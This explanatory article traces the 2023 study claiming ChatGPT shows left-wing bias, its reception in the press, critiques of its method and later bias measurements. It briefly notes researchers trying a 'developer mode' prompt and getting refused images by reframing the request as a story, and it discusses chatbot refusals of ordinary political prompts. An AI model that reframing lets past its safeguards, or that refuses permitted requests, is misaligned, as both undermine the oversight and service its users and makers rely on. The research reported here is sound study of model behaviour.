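# How the Press, Politicians and AI Companies Received the 2023 Study Finding Left-Leaning Bias in ChatGPT

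## What the study measured and what it claimed

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. It runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues, researchers in Britain and Brazil, gave ChatGPT a political questionnaire 100 times. The journal Public Choice published their study, *More human than human*, on 17 August 2023. They concluded that the chatbot had a "significant and systematic political bias" toward the Democrats in the United States, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva in Brazil and the Labour Party in Britain.

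ChatGPT had gained more than 100 million users within months of its launch, and the researchers warned that a biased chatbot could affect elections much as biased newspapers and social media might. Their paper also offered statistics on whether ChatGPT was politically biased, which American politicians and commentators had been arguing about since the winter, mostly using screenshots as evidence.

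### The quarrel before August 2023

The charge that ChatGPT was "woke", a word critics use for progressive views on issues such as race and gender, is nearly as old as the product. According to The Daily Beast, Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later cut ties with it, tweeted in December 2022 about the danger "of training AI to be woke", which he equated with training it to lie. USA Today's *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023) instead traced the charge to an article in the conservative magazine National Review. Musk's tweet probably came first, in which case the magazine spread an existing complaint. By early March 2023, the label "woke AI" was familiar enough that TIME's *Elon Musk Is Bringing the Culture Wars to AI* (Perrigo, 2023) used it when describing Musk's reported plan for a rival venture.

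Two requests for poems brought the complaint to a mass audience. In late January 2023 users noticed that ChatGPT would write verses admiring President Joe Biden but refused to do the same for Donald Trump. The managing editor of AllSides, a website that rates media bias, tried both requests on 31 January and got the same result, which the site published as *Biased AI?*. The next day, a tweet showing the contrast drew 29 million views, according to Semafor's *ChatGPT's creators can't figure out why it won't talk about Trump*, and Musk called the matter "a serious concern". On 4 February Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, posted his own test. The Washington Examiner reported that ChatGPT would not write positively about Cruz but did so for Fidel Castro, the late Cuban dictator.

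Semafor pointed out that conservatives were claiming both that OpenAI's staff had deliberately made ChatGPT refuse certain subjects and that the answers it did give leaned left. The poems are mainly evidence about the refusals, which Semafor's reporting suggested were accidental. OpenAI had no rule about Trump, but human raters who marked down incendiary text may have taught the model to avoid a name that attracts so much of it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded "shortcomings around bias" and promised more neutral default settings. In mid-February OpenAI followed with a blog post acknowledging that users had shared outputs they considered politically biased, as Fortune (2023) reported.

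The screenshot of ChatGPT refusing to write a poem about Trump recorded one answer on one day. Brookings, a Washington think tank, got the same refusal in mid-April but found in early May that ChatGPT would write the poem.

Some researchers had meanwhile turned to questionnaires, most often the Political Compass, a popular online test that places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. It has 62 statements, answered on a four-point scale with no neutral option. In January 2023 a team from the Technical University of Munich and the University of Hamburg posted a preprint, a paper not yet reviewed by a journal, which attributed a "pro-environmental, left-libertarian orientation" to ChatGPT. According to *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), a later paper on such tests, the team typed each statement into the chat window by hand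 and used a forced-choice prompt, which makes the model pick one of a few fixed options. ChatGPT's answers scored about −7 on the economic axis and −5 on the social one, on scales from −10 to 10. The team then repeated the original prompt once and tried a few variations, including a reversed order, a more formal wording and a Spanish translation. The result held, according to the summary in *Personality testing of Large Language Models* (2023).

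The researcher David Rozado published a similar placement in February, without robustness tests. In March the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, announced another of his reports in *New Report Finds Bias in ChatGPT* (2023). Motoki and colleagues submitted their paper three days later. A left-libertarian score on the Political Compass had already been reported when their paper appeared. Their contribution was to ask the questions far more often and to compare the answers with those of named parties.

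### From 62 statements to one coefficient

Motoki and colleagues scored every answer on a four-point scale from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 3 ("strongly agree"). They first gave the model the statements without a persona to get its default answers. Then they got persona answers by telling it to answer as an average Democrat and as an average Republican. The University of East Anglia, where Motoki works, described the model in its press release as "version 3.5", which the software developer Simon Willison and other critics soon disputed.

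The study measured how close ChatGPT's default answers came to the answers it gave when impersonating a Democrat or a Republican. No actual voters were surveyed. The researchers defended this substitution, which critics would later challenge forcefully, by citing earlier experiments in which LLMs had reproduced the survey answers of particular social groups. They also asked ChatGPT to define an average and a radical member of each party and judged the definitions sound.

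The design had a clear advantage because its main result did not depend on the Political Compass's scoring system. Psychologists might doubt that the test measures ideology well, but the authors compared default and persona answers statement by statement. This comparison only required that answers to the statements depend on political beliefs.

An LLM picks its words partly at random, so it can answer "agree" to a question one time and "disagree" the next. The study therefore ran the whole questionnaire 100 times for each persona, reshuffling the questions each time, for a total of 6,200 answers per persona. For many questions, a single persona's answers ranged over the entire scale, and some runs by the same persona landed on opposite sides of an axis on the Political Compass chart. Earlier researchers had given the test only once or twice, so they could have drawn an untypical run.

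They then condensed each set of 100 answers into one number by bootstrapping, a standard way of estimating how far an average might shift by chance. From the 100 answers to a given question, the computer draws 100 at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some answers appear several times and others never. It takes the mean of that sample and repeats this 1,000 times. The average of all those means is almost exactly the mean of the original 100 answers. The technique adds a measure of the spread around it.

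The last step was a regression, which fits a straight line through the 62 pairs of averages:

Default answer = β₀ + β₁ × persona answer + error

The coefficient β₁ is how much the default answer rises, across statements, for each one-point rise in the persona's answer. Motoki and colleagues expected an unbiased model to have a β₁ of zero for both Democrats and Republicans, meaning its default answers would align with neither. A positive value indicates alignment and a negative value indicates opposition. They interpreted the constant, β₀, as the average disagreement, on a scale from 0 (perfect agreement) to 3 (total opposition).

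Zero alignment is a debatable standard, because a chatbot that shared views common to ordinary Democrats and Republicans would show some alignment with both. In practice, the study's conclusion rests more on the difference between ChatGPT's alignment with Democrats and its alignment with Republicans than on how far either is from zero.

On Question 8, ChatGPT's default answers averaged 2.05, compared with 2.36 for its Democrat persona and 1.37 for its Republican persona. The default answers never fell below "agree" in 100 rounds, so their average implies 95 answers of "agree" and 5 of "strongly agree". The Democrat persona agreed slightly more strongly, while the Republican persona's average was closer to "disagree". The default average was 0.31 points from the Democrat average and 0.68 from the Republican one.

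### The results

Over all 62 statements, the American personas gave these values:

| Persona | Coefficient (β₁) | Constant (β₀) | Correlation with default answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Democrat | 0.838 | 0.123 | 0.957 |
| Radical Democrat | 0.601 | 0.478 | 0.935 |
| Average Republican | −0.193 (not significant) | 1.679 | −0.118 |
| Radical Republican | −0.916 | 2.793 | −0.859 |

The correlation is the same coefficient after standardising, and it runs from −1 to 1. For the average Democrat it was 0.96. From the Democrat persona's 2.36 on question 8, the fitted line predicts a default answer of 2.10, close to the actual 2.05. The line for the average Republican predicts 1.41, which is 0.64 too low. Across the questionnaire, the Democrat persona's answers account for about 92% of the variation in the default answers, and the average Republican's for about 1%.

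The correlation of 0.96 means that ChatGPT's default answers tended to be higher on the statements where the Democrat persona's answers were higher, not that ChatGPT agreed with Democrats on 96% of issues. The correlation with the average Republican persona, −0.12, is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Only the radical Republican persona's answers ran opposite to the default answers, with a correlation of −0.86.

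The average Republican persona gave rather odd answers, which makes the jump between the two Republicans harder to interpret. On question 1 it agreed more strongly (2.41) than the average Democrat (2.01), while the radical Republican disagreed (0.81). Its runs also clustered nearer the centre of the Political Compass chart than the average Democrat's. A persona with such mixed answers will correlate weakly with almost anything, which may explain part of the −0.12.

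The researchers repeated the exercise for Brazil and Britain with simulated supporters of the main rival camps. ChatGPT's default answers correlated at 0.97 with those of a Lula supporter and at 0.98 with those of a Labour supporter. The correlations with supporters of Jair Bolsonaro and the Conservative Party were more strongly negative than the correlation with the average Republican.

### The authors' checks

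The radical personas tested whether the model could distinguish degrees of partisanship. As the researchers expected, the coefficient for Democrats fell from 0.838 to 0.601, and the one for Republicans turned sharply negative. But the correlation with the radical Democrat stayed almost as high as before. The radical persona gave more extreme answers but tended to lean the same way on the same statements.

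In a second check, Motoki and colleagues tested whether the party labels alone might produce the pattern. They had ChatGPT write 62 politically neutral questions and checked by hand that the answers did not depend on politics. On these questions, the Democrat and Republican personas' answers both correlated strongly with the default answers, and to a similar degree.

The check on professions gave a messier result. "More Human than Human" compared ChatGPT's answers as members of various occupations with its answers as the party personas. Economists, professors, journalists and government employees matched the Democrat, broadly in line with surveys of those groups, although the researchers found the journalist's correlation of 0.94 surprisingly high. The businessman leaned Republican by less than they had expected, and the military persona was closer to the Democrat, even though the American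 military leans Republican. They took this as further evidence of a Democratic bias. It can equally count against the method, since a model that gives a soldier the wrong politics may also give a Republican the wrong opinions. The paper partly concedes this, saying that ChatGPT "may not produce answers representative of the population" for some characteristics.

They also switched to a ten-point scale and to a different questionnaire, the Political Coordinates test from the website IDRlabs, and reported that the results held. Both variations still compared default answers with persona answers, so they tested the choice of questionnaire but not the choice of personas.

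### What the authors claimed and what they could not tell

Motoki and colleagues concluded from these numbers that the bias was "strong and systematic". They also wrote that ChatGPT, and LLMs in general, could extend or even amplify the problems that the internet and social media already pose for politics. That claim goes well beyond their data, because they tested one company's product and measured no effect on any user. They relied on an earlier experiment by other researchers for the idea that slanted chatbots change minds. They also recommended their method as an easy form of public oversight, because it needs neither access to a model's inner workings nor advanced programming skills.

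The researchers were more careful about causes. They suggested that the lean might have come from the training data, either because OpenAI's cleaning had left existing biases in place or because its developers had introduced their own through the material they added. It might also have come from the algorithm, since machine-learning systems can exaggerate patterns already present in their data. The researchers tried to push ChatGPT into a kind of "developer mode" and asked it about biased data or instructions, but it answered only that it and OpenAI were unbiased. They thought that data and algorithm most likely both played some part, and left separating the two to future research.

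## How news outlets reported the study

The University of East Anglia announced the paper on 17 August 2023 in a press release that changed Motoki and colleagues' phrase "significant and systematic political bias" to "significant and systemic left-wing bias".

A systematic error repeats in the same direction, as when a bathroom scale always reads two kilos too high. A systemic fault comes from how people built or run the whole system. The researchers asked the same questions 100 times and the lean kept recurring, so the study could support the word "systematic". It could not support "systemic", because they saw only the model's answers. The press office acknowledged further down the release that the project "did not set out to determine the reasons" for the bias.

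Reporters tended to copy the word they had read, so whether they wrote "systemic" or "systematic" is a fair clue to their source. "Systemic" appears in Acres (2023), in *ChatGPT shows 'significant and systemic' left-wing bias, study finds*, which the British regional outlet This is the Coast carried, and in reports by Gript in Ireland and DT Next in India. Outlets that quoted the paper's abstract, directly or through another newspaper, kept "systematic".

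The press office also called the work "the first largescale study using a consistent, evidenced-based analysis", a claim that the abstract does not make. The study collected a large number of answers, but it covered only one company's product, and a team that included Chan Park of Carnegie Mellon University had tested 14 language models earlier that summer. The claim to be first therefore depends heavily on the words "consistent, evidenced-based". DT Next repeated the line as fact, while Gript attributed it to the authors. TechRound, a British business site, reported that the academics made a bolder claim, that theirs was the first large-scale study "to find proof of any inbuilt political favouritism".

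The release listed the authors' extra checks as signs of rigour but left out the results, including the awkward one for the military persona.

### The headlines

The paper came out at one minute past midnight in Britain, when it was still the evening of 16 August in Washington. Gerrit De Vynck (2023) covered it for the Washington Post that day in *ChatGPT has a liberal bias, research on AI’s political responses shows*. The headline presented the bias as fact, but De Vynck wrote in his opening sentence only that the paper "suggests" a liberal bias. He treated the finding as a sign that AI companies were struggling to control their products, and discussed it alongside other research on chatbots.

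Mail Online made the strongest claim, in *ChatGPT DOES have a left-wing bias, study finds* (Chadwick, 2023), which said that users had suspected such a bias since the chatbot's release and that a scientific study now "confirms this". But many of the users' complaints were about ChatGPT refusing to write certain things, such as a poem praising Donald Trump, and the researchers had not tested refusals. The College Fix's *ChatGPT has ‘systematic political bias’ towards the left* also conflated refusals with the bias the study measured. Its student reporter asked ChatGPT for poems about Trump and Joe Biden and wrote that she had "found similar results".

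Gizmodo's *WokeGPT* took its headline from Elon Musk's nickname for the chatbot, but the article was more cautious than the headline. Gizmodo wrote "if the study's findings are correct", and thought it far more likely that ChatGPT had picked up a lean from its training data than that OpenAI's engineers had put one there. A columnist at the technology site BGR already believed the chatbot was biased, as the title of *I’m not surprised ChatGPT shows ‘robust evidence’ of liberal bias* (2023) shows. The news agency IPS extended the accusation to AI in general in the title of *Artificial Intelligence Faces Charges of Left-Wing Political Bias* (2023), though the article was mostly the university's press release.

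The conservative outlet The Blaze worked from a New York Post story. Its article, *ChatGPT shows 'significant and systematic political bias' toward the left*, quoted the paper at unusual length, including a sentence in which the authors called the pattern "a sort of bias rather than a mechanical result from the algorithm". The Blaze left out their discussion of possible causes, where they wrote that the algorithm probably did play some part. Without that discussion, a reader could easily take the sentence to mean that somebody had put the bias there on purpose.

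The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors and hosted by the magazine Reason, just reproduced the abstract. This avoided introducing errors but gave readers no help in judging the study's claims.

### The missing Republicans

De Vynck wrote that the researchers asked ChatGPT to answer as supporters of liberal parties in the three countries might, then compared those answers with its unprompted ones. The article did not mention the Republican, Conservative and Bolsonaro personas.

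The comparison makes no sense without the answers ChatGPT gave while imitating a Republican, because its default answers might resemble those just as much as the ones it gave while imitating a Democrat. This happened with the researchers' politically neutral questions. Someone who heard only about the Democrat would have to conclude that ChatGPT was biased toward the Democrats on questions that had nothing to do with politics.

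The authors and their university had not explained the study's design clearly. In the abstract, the authors described asking ChatGPT to impersonate "someone from a given side of the political spectrum", which a hurried reader could take to mean one side only. The university's press office wrote of people "from across the political spectrum", but named the Democrats, Labour and Lula without naming any of their opponents.

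Other outlets repeated the Washington Post's mistake. Gizmodo, which credited the newspaper for the study's conclusion, described only the left-wing personas. The Brussels news site Brussels Signal did the same in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT leans liberal, research shows*, in wording close to De Vynck's. The news digest Improve the News repeated both distortions, crediting Sky News for "systemic" and the Washington Post for a test that used only "a left-wing perspective".

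Many outlets got this right. The technology site TechSpot named the Republicans, the Conservatives and Jair Bolsonaro in *Study reveals left-wing bias in ChatGPT's responses*. The South Korean newspaper The Asia Business Daily did too, although its headline called Lula a "Left-Wing Godfather". Other errors were isolated. The Blaze reported that the researchers had asked each question 1,000 times, apparently confusing the 100 rounds of questions with the 1,000 rounds of resampling. TechRound wrote that ChatGPT had "a significant prejudice towards the right-wing", presumably meaning against it.

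In Brazil, where Lula had beaten Bolsonaro less than a year earlier, Alessandro Rizza wrote a commentary for the research firm Instituto Methodus in late August. Two paragraphs follow the Washington Post's article almost sentence by sentence in Portuguese, but elsewhere Rizza described left-wing and right-wing voters. Rizza accepted the result but wondered what the scientists had expected to find, since people supply everything ChatGPT learns from and nobody is neutral.

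Brazilian newspapers also covered the study, some of them much later. The website of the São Paulo business school Insper ran a profile of the Brazilian co-author Victor Rodrigues, who also goes by Victor Rangel. The profile, *Article by Insper M.Sc. student on ChatGPT political bias becomes a reference* (Steiw, 2025), listed the Washington Post and Forbes among the outlets that had covered the 2023 paper. Its Brazilian example was Nexo, which published its article in January 2025.

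### What Motoki told reporters

Motoki spoke to several outlets and was often more careful than their headlines. "If the bias were to the right, we should be equally concerned," he told Sky News, in an interview that Brussels Signal quoted. He made the point more firmly in an email to The College Fix, writing that "the main concern is not that it is biased to the left". The College Fix, a conservative site, printed the remark in full. The Washington Post, Gizmodo and The Blaze carried nothing like it, so the omission did not follow party lines.

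He worried that people trust a machine that presents itself as impartial. "If you ask it 'are you neutral', it says 'oh I am!'", he said in comments that TechRound printed. He told De Vynck that this could erode public trust and "maybe even" influence election results. When The College Fix raised the effect on students, he replied that the evidence suggested ChatGPT could sway their political views, "although we do not directly study it". The study did not directly examine effects on elections either.

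IPS asked whether users could get around the bias. Motoki answered that the study "does not directly address this issue" and that its main contribution was a simple way to measure bias, which would help the public hold the makers of these systems to account. He added that an organisation had asked him for a technical report using the method, but that a non-disclosure agreement prevented him from naming it.

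He later told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that the project "all started as a conversation between friends" who had noticed people alleging political bias based on a single exchange with the chatbot.

### Who else was asked

When the study came out, the Science Media Centre, a British organisation that supplies reporters with experts' comments on science stories, published three comments in its *expert reaction to study measuring political bias in ChatGPT*. Stuart Armstrong of the start-up Aligned AI doubted that the study revealed much about bias, and Nello Cristianini of the University of Bath objected to the choice of questionnaire. Duc Pham of the University of Birmingham accepted the result and called for openness about training data. None of the eight outlets below quoted any of these experts.

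| Outlet | Personas described | Outside comment in its report |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post | Left only | Two researchers, on chatbots in general |
| Gizmodo | Left only | None |
| Brussels Signal | Left only | Unnamed "experts", on chatbots in general |
| The Blaze | Both sides | None |
| IPS | Both sides | None on the study |
| TechRound | Both sides | The computer scientist Wendy Hall, on the threat to democracy |
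| The College Fix | Not described | Professors, on students cheating |
| TechSpot | Both sides | None until its correction |

Reporters were more diligent about contacting the companies. De Vynck contacted OpenAI, Google and Meta but got no immediate reply, and according to The Blaze, the New York Post got no reply from OpenAI either. OpenAI referred Gizmodo to a blog post from February.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor soon complained in *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* (2023) that the press had reported the paper "unquestioningly". They had checked the Washington Post and Forbes and found that neither included comment on the paper from an independent researcher.

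"Unquestioningly" is too strong a word for the Washington Post's article. De Vynck wrote that this paper and the one from Park's team had "some inherent shortcomings", that ideas of what counts as liberal differ between countries, and that critics had long faulted the Political Compass for reducing complex views to a four-square grid. But Narayanan and Kapoor were right about the missing comment, because the article did not quote Park or Soroush Vosoughi of Dartmouth College on what Motoki and colleagues had done. Park talked about her own team's research and how polarised text on the internet shapes chatbots. Vosoughi, who had worked on a system for making biased text more neutral, said that the web was unlikely ever to be "perfectly neutral".

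Readers can easily mistake general remarks like these for support for the study. Dartmouth's Program in Quantitative Social Science, with which Vosoughi is affiliated, publicised the quotation on a page titled *Research shows ChatGPT leans toward liberalism*. Park had warned of a "vicious cycle" in which chatbots learn from text that other chatbots have written. Brussels Signal presented this as something "experts warn" about, in an article on a study she had no part in.

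Narayanan and Kapoor named only two outlets, which is weak evidence for a judgement about "the media", but the other reports in the table support their view. When first published, none of the eight reports quoted an outsider who had assessed the paper. Reporters on a same-day deadline could have used the Science Media Centre's comments, even if they could hardly be expected to find every flaw in the method themselves.

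### How far the criticism travelled

Willison linked to the Princeton critique on his blog on 19 August, two days after the paper came out, and called it "an excellent debunking". The critique's main charges were that the researchers had tested a different model from the one behind ChatGPT and had forced it to give opinions.

TechSpot responded the next day by adding a correction at the top of its story and changing the headline to *Study reveals left-wing bias in ChatGPT's responses (Correction: it doesn't)*. The new headline was also an overstatement, because Narayanan and Kapoor had not concluded that ChatGPT was unbiased. They had written that it might well express liberal views but that the paper provided "little evidence of it". TechSpot also reported that GPT-4, then the more advanced version, had refused to give an opinion on 84% of the questions in their test. It didn't mention that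 GPT-3.5, which most people used because it was free, had refused on only 53%. TechSpot left its original account of the findings in place below the correction.

In a TechSpot forum thread titled *Article on debunked ChatGPT paper*, one reader wanted more than a correction and urged the site to apply some critical thought "rather than just rewriting a press release".

Cointelegraph, a cryptocurrency news site that had also covered the study, followed up with an article on the academic dispute, which the Indonesian outlet VOI summarised in *Academics Dispute Opinions Regarding Research Papers*. Cointelegraph had heard from Rodrigues, and VOI noted that the authors did not regard their paper as the "last word on ChatGPT's political bias". VOI also misreported the criticism. According to VOI, Narayanan had objected that the experiment merely asked ChatGPT to act as a member of a political party,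 a description that omits the default answers. The objection in the Princeton post was that the researchers had relied on the model itself to work out what Democrats and Republicans think.

The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge relayed the critique in *ChatGPT Would Vote Democrat, New Study Finds* and blamed both researchers and journalists. Its author argued that any sign of partisanship in a chatbot is sure to draw attention, so a finding of right-wing bias would have spread just as fast, and that this attention rewards people for looking for partisanship.

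Gizmodo and The Blaze did not correct their articles. SciTechDaily, a science news site, republished the university's press release on 10 September, three weeks after the critique had appeared. On 23 September the New York Post published Calder and Bardolf (2023), *NYC schools ‘embrace’ ChatGPT, other AI, but critics warn of lefty bias*, which the University of East Anglia lists among the press coverage of Motoki's work. The article reported that the city's public schools were adopting AI tools and that critics objected, citing the alleged bias.

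## Whether the evidence supports the headline

The study supports the headline that ChatGPT has a left-wing bias only if four things are true. The researchers must have tested ChatGPT, its forced-choice answers must reflect how it treats ordinary users, its personas must answer as real Democrats and Republicans would, and default answers that are closer to one persona's than to the other's must amount to bias. Critics disputed all four within days. The study's evidence is too weak to support the headline, although later researchers using other methods have mostly found that chatbots lean left on American political questions.

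### Which model the researchers ran

Narayanan and Kapoor accused the researchers of testing text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, instead of ChatGPT. The study's online appendix confirms this, naming text-davinci-003 as the model to which their program sent its requests. The researchers defended the choice by pointing out that OpenAI described ChatGPT as based on the "GPT-3.5 series", which also included text-davinci-003.

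The press office wrote "version 3.5", which turned GPT-3.5, the name of a model family, into a version of ChatGPT. Academics used the name just as loosely. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, described text-davinci-003 as "colloquially known as GPT-3.5".

Testing the wrong model was a serious mistake in a paper with ChatGPT in its title, but it does not by itself invalidate the finding. OpenAI had said in February 2023 that it trained ChatGPT to decline to give opinions on controversial political questions, so ChatGPT users might never see the answers an older model gave. But Colin Fraser, who posted his own tests on Twitter, got the study's general result from ChatGPT itself, according to Birchtree's *Figuring out how to report on the fundamental chaos of LLMs*. Narayanan, however, had listed the mistake among four "independently"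 fatal flaws, in a post that Pixel Envy's *Claims About ChatGPT's Supposed Liberal Bias Are Wildly Overstated* quoted.

### Answers without a forced choice

In Narayanan and Kapoor's retest on the same 62 statements, GPT-4 declined 52 and answered five directly, while GPT-3.5 declined 33 and answered 24. On the rest, the models disclaimed any personal opinion but then offered a view. When the models had to choose from fixed options, both answered directly about 80% of the time.

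The model answered the study's prompt every time. The prompt told it to leave out any explanation and to return each statement on a line with the model's choice, an average Democrat's and an average Republican's, separated by vertical bars. Narayanan and Kapoor guessed that OpenAI had trained its models to follow requests for a rigid format because the output often feeds another program, which a refusal might break.

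Hardly anyone uses a chatbot to fill in a political questionnaire, so its answers to one are poor evidence of what users encounter. Small changes to the questionnaire can also greatly change the results. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that the wording of the prompt strongly affected language models' scores.

The retest also has a gap, since it counted refusals but did not measure the slant of what ChatGPT wrote. Narayanan and Kapoor classed an answer as a refusal if it reported only the view of a third party, such as scientists or economists, but such an answer can still favour one side. They also found that the free version gave a direct opinion on 39% of the statements, which they thought fell well short of how a chatbot should behave.

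### The order of the parties

Fraser objected mainly to the order of the three answers. On every line, the model gave its own answer, then the Democrat's, then the Republican's. An LLM writes from left to right, and each word it has written affects the next. Fraser found that ChatGPT's answers matched the Democrat's more often only when the prompt named the Democrat first, and that naming the Republican first reversed the result. Birchtree reported that, across Fraser's tests, ChatGPT's answers matched those of the first-named party 81% of the time.

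Motoki and colleagues reshuffled the statements in each of their 100 rounds to guard against order effects. This changed the order of the lines but not the order within each line, so the Democrat's answer always came straight after the model's own. Repetition and resampling would make any error caused by that fixed order look more precise without reducing it.

In the appendix averages, the default answer was closer to the Democrat persona's than to the Republican's on 58 of the 62 statements. One would expect this if the model tended to repeat what it had just written, which is Fraser's explanation, or if it had a strong Democratic bias. Running the questionnaire with the parties swapped would have helped to tell the two apart, but the paper's list of robustness tests does not include this.

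Fraser's evidence also has a weakness, because he tested ChatGPT while the study used text-davinci-003. Critics who faulted the study for using the wrong model were relying on tests of a different model from the one in the study. His tests are good evidence that the prompt cannot measure ChatGPT's politics, and they make the same fault likely in text-davinci-003 but do not prove it.

He also found signs that ChatGPT stopped following its instructions partway through the long list and began answering every question the same way. This was probably not widespread in the original study, where the default averages ranged from 0.31 to 2.14 on a scale of 0 to 3. A model that ignored most of the statements could not have separated them so clearly. Still, asking each question separately is safer. Brookings' *The politics of AI* did so in April 2023, opening a new chat for every assertion, and found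 that the order of an assertion and its opposite made no difference.

### How well the model impersonated voters

Statement 1 is that economic globalisation, if inevitable, "should primarily serve humanity" rather than multinational corporations. The average Republican persona agreed with it (2.41) and the radical one disagreed (0.81).

A radical would normally hold a stronger version of the average member's view, not the opposite one. The average Republican's answer might still be realistic, since many conservative voters distrust multinationals. But switching to the ten-point version of the questionnaire turned the same persona's firm agreement into mild disagreement, with a score of 4.34, just below the midpoint.

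The personas' answers were even less stable on "The freer the market, the freer the people". On the four-point scale, the Republican agreed (2.31) and the Democrat leaned towards disagreeing (1.26). On the ten-point scale, the Democrat agreed more strongly than the Republican, by 8.13 to 6.62. The researchers had included the ten-point scale to check their result, and the overall correlations may well have held, but the personas' answers did not reflect settled party positions.

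Stuart Armstrong told the Science Media Centre that if ChatGPT is bad at playing the personas, it will look biased even when its ordinary answers are not. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that an earlier paper had avoided this problem by using survey data from real people.

The study's best defence is its test with radical personas, in which the coefficients moved in the expected directions. That shows the model could tell a moderate from an extremist, but not that either persona resembled actual voters. The radical Republican came close to agreeing (1.82) that "Astrology accurately explains many things", while the radical Democrat strongly disagreed (0.20). Belief in astrology is not a familiar Republican position, so the model may have given its radical Republican the less respectable answer.

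Their check with neutral questions was easy to pass because the questions asked what people in general prefer, such as whether they would rather sleep in a comfortable bed or on a hard floor. A Democrat and a Republican had little reason to answer differently. The check makes it unlikely that the party labels alone produced the gap, but it does not rule out Fraser's explanation, because a model could match the first-named party and then contrast with the second only when a statement was political.

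### Closeness to a party and bias

Even if ChatGPT's impersonations were perfect, being closer to Democrats would not necessarily be a bias. Armstrong argued that many politicised questions have correct answers, so ChatGPT might side with one party because that party is more often right. He said it could also be inaccurate and side with the party that is more often wrong. He wanted the researchers to compare its answers with the facts as well as with ideologies.

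The statement on astrology illustrates his point. The model's default answer averaged 0.70, against 0.76 for the average Democrat and 1.15 for the average Republican, so the study's method counts rejecting astrology as evidence of a Democratic lean. But his objection doesn't extend to statements on the death penalty, abortion or taxing the rich. Answers to those depend largely on values, so factual accuracy could not explain a consistent lean.

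Nello Cristianini objected to the use of the Political Compass, which he called a popular online questionnaire rather than "a validated research tool". Motoki and colleagues had anticipated this objection, writing that the questions "definitely possess" the one property their method needed, which was that answers depend on political beliefs. That defence is fair for most of the 62 statements but weak for the one about astrology and for "Some people are naturally unlucky".

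The questionnaire is also unbalanced, which is less of a problem for this study than for others. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) counted 36 statements on the Political Compass that express right-wing views and 20 that express left-wing ones, so a model that tends to disagree with everything would land on the left of the chart. In the 2023 study, a uniform tendency to disagree would lower all the default answers without changing their correlations with the personas' answers.

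### The authors' second paper

Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025) answered some of these criticisms in *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*. They acknowledged that the earlier study had compared GPT-3.5 with its own impersonations. This time they compared GPT-4 with real people, using a 2021 survey by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. They had GPT-4 answer Pew's questions 200 times as an average American and compared its answers with the survey results on 19 items. They also gave each persona its own prompt, which removed the problem of party order.

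The real average American was closer to left-wing than to right-wing respondents, and GPT-4's answers as an average American were even closer to the left-wing ones. In a regression like the one in the 2023 study, GPT-4's answers had a coefficient of 0.752 on those of left-wing Americans, against 0.447 for the actual public. This gap is only suggestive, because with 19 items the model's coefficient has a standard error of 0.164. Some of the gap may also come from averaging, since the mean of a divided public is near the middle, while a model answering as one person has to pick an option. GPT-4's answers were also estimates of what Americans think, so errors in them do not establish that its default answers are slanted.

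To address the complaint that people rarely ask chatbots to fill in questionnaires, the researchers also had GPT-4 write short essays on 19 themes from a general, a left-wing and a right-wing perspective. They then used another language model to measure how similar the texts were. The general essays were closer to the left-wing ones on 13 themes, closer to the right-wing ones on four, including American military supremacy, and equally close to both on two. This result is more qualified than the "strong and systematic" bias reported in 2023, although it still relies on GPT-4 to represent what the left and right would write.

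The researchers' clearest evidence of unequal treatment came from images. ChatGPT refused to draw a right-wing perspective on three of the themes (racial equality, racial disparities and the acceptance of transgender people) but did not refuse any left-wing requests. It produced the refused images when they asked for a story about an academic requesting them, and they found nothing offensive in the results.

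### Other measurements

Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, tested language models without assigning them personas. He had them write thousands of policy recommendations and comments on public figures, then checked whether their vocabulary was closer to that of Democrats or Republicans in Congress. He used an OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, to label the recommendations as left, centrist or right and to rate the tone of the comments. He also gave each model three political questionnaires ten times.

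The chatbots as a group leaned left on all four of Rozado's methods. In his combined ranking of 20 models from least to most biased, GPT-3.5 Turbo came tenth and GPT-4o seventeenth. Agreement between different methods is better evidence than any one questionnaire, but each method can be inaccurate. Rozado conceded that phrases favoured by Democrats, such as "gun violence", may be more common in everyday English. An OpenAI model did the judging for two of the methods, so any bias of its own could have affected the scores.

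*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which Andrew Hall of Stanford and two colleagues had more than 10,000 Americans rate 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant, but because Democrats also saw one, the result is hard to attribute to conservative grievance. Raters perceived OpenAI's models as the most slanted, with four times the slant of Google's. These ratings measure perception, and Hall acknowledged that an answer people see as neutral may not be accurate.

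The Washington Post adapted these questions for newer models and asked them to answer in no more than 30 words (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). A reporter marked each answer as containing left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

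OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, objected that the test did not reflect how most people use its products. The test's 30-word limit cannot fully explain OpenAI's result. The limit makes it harder to present both sides, but Gemini presented both sides under the same limit.

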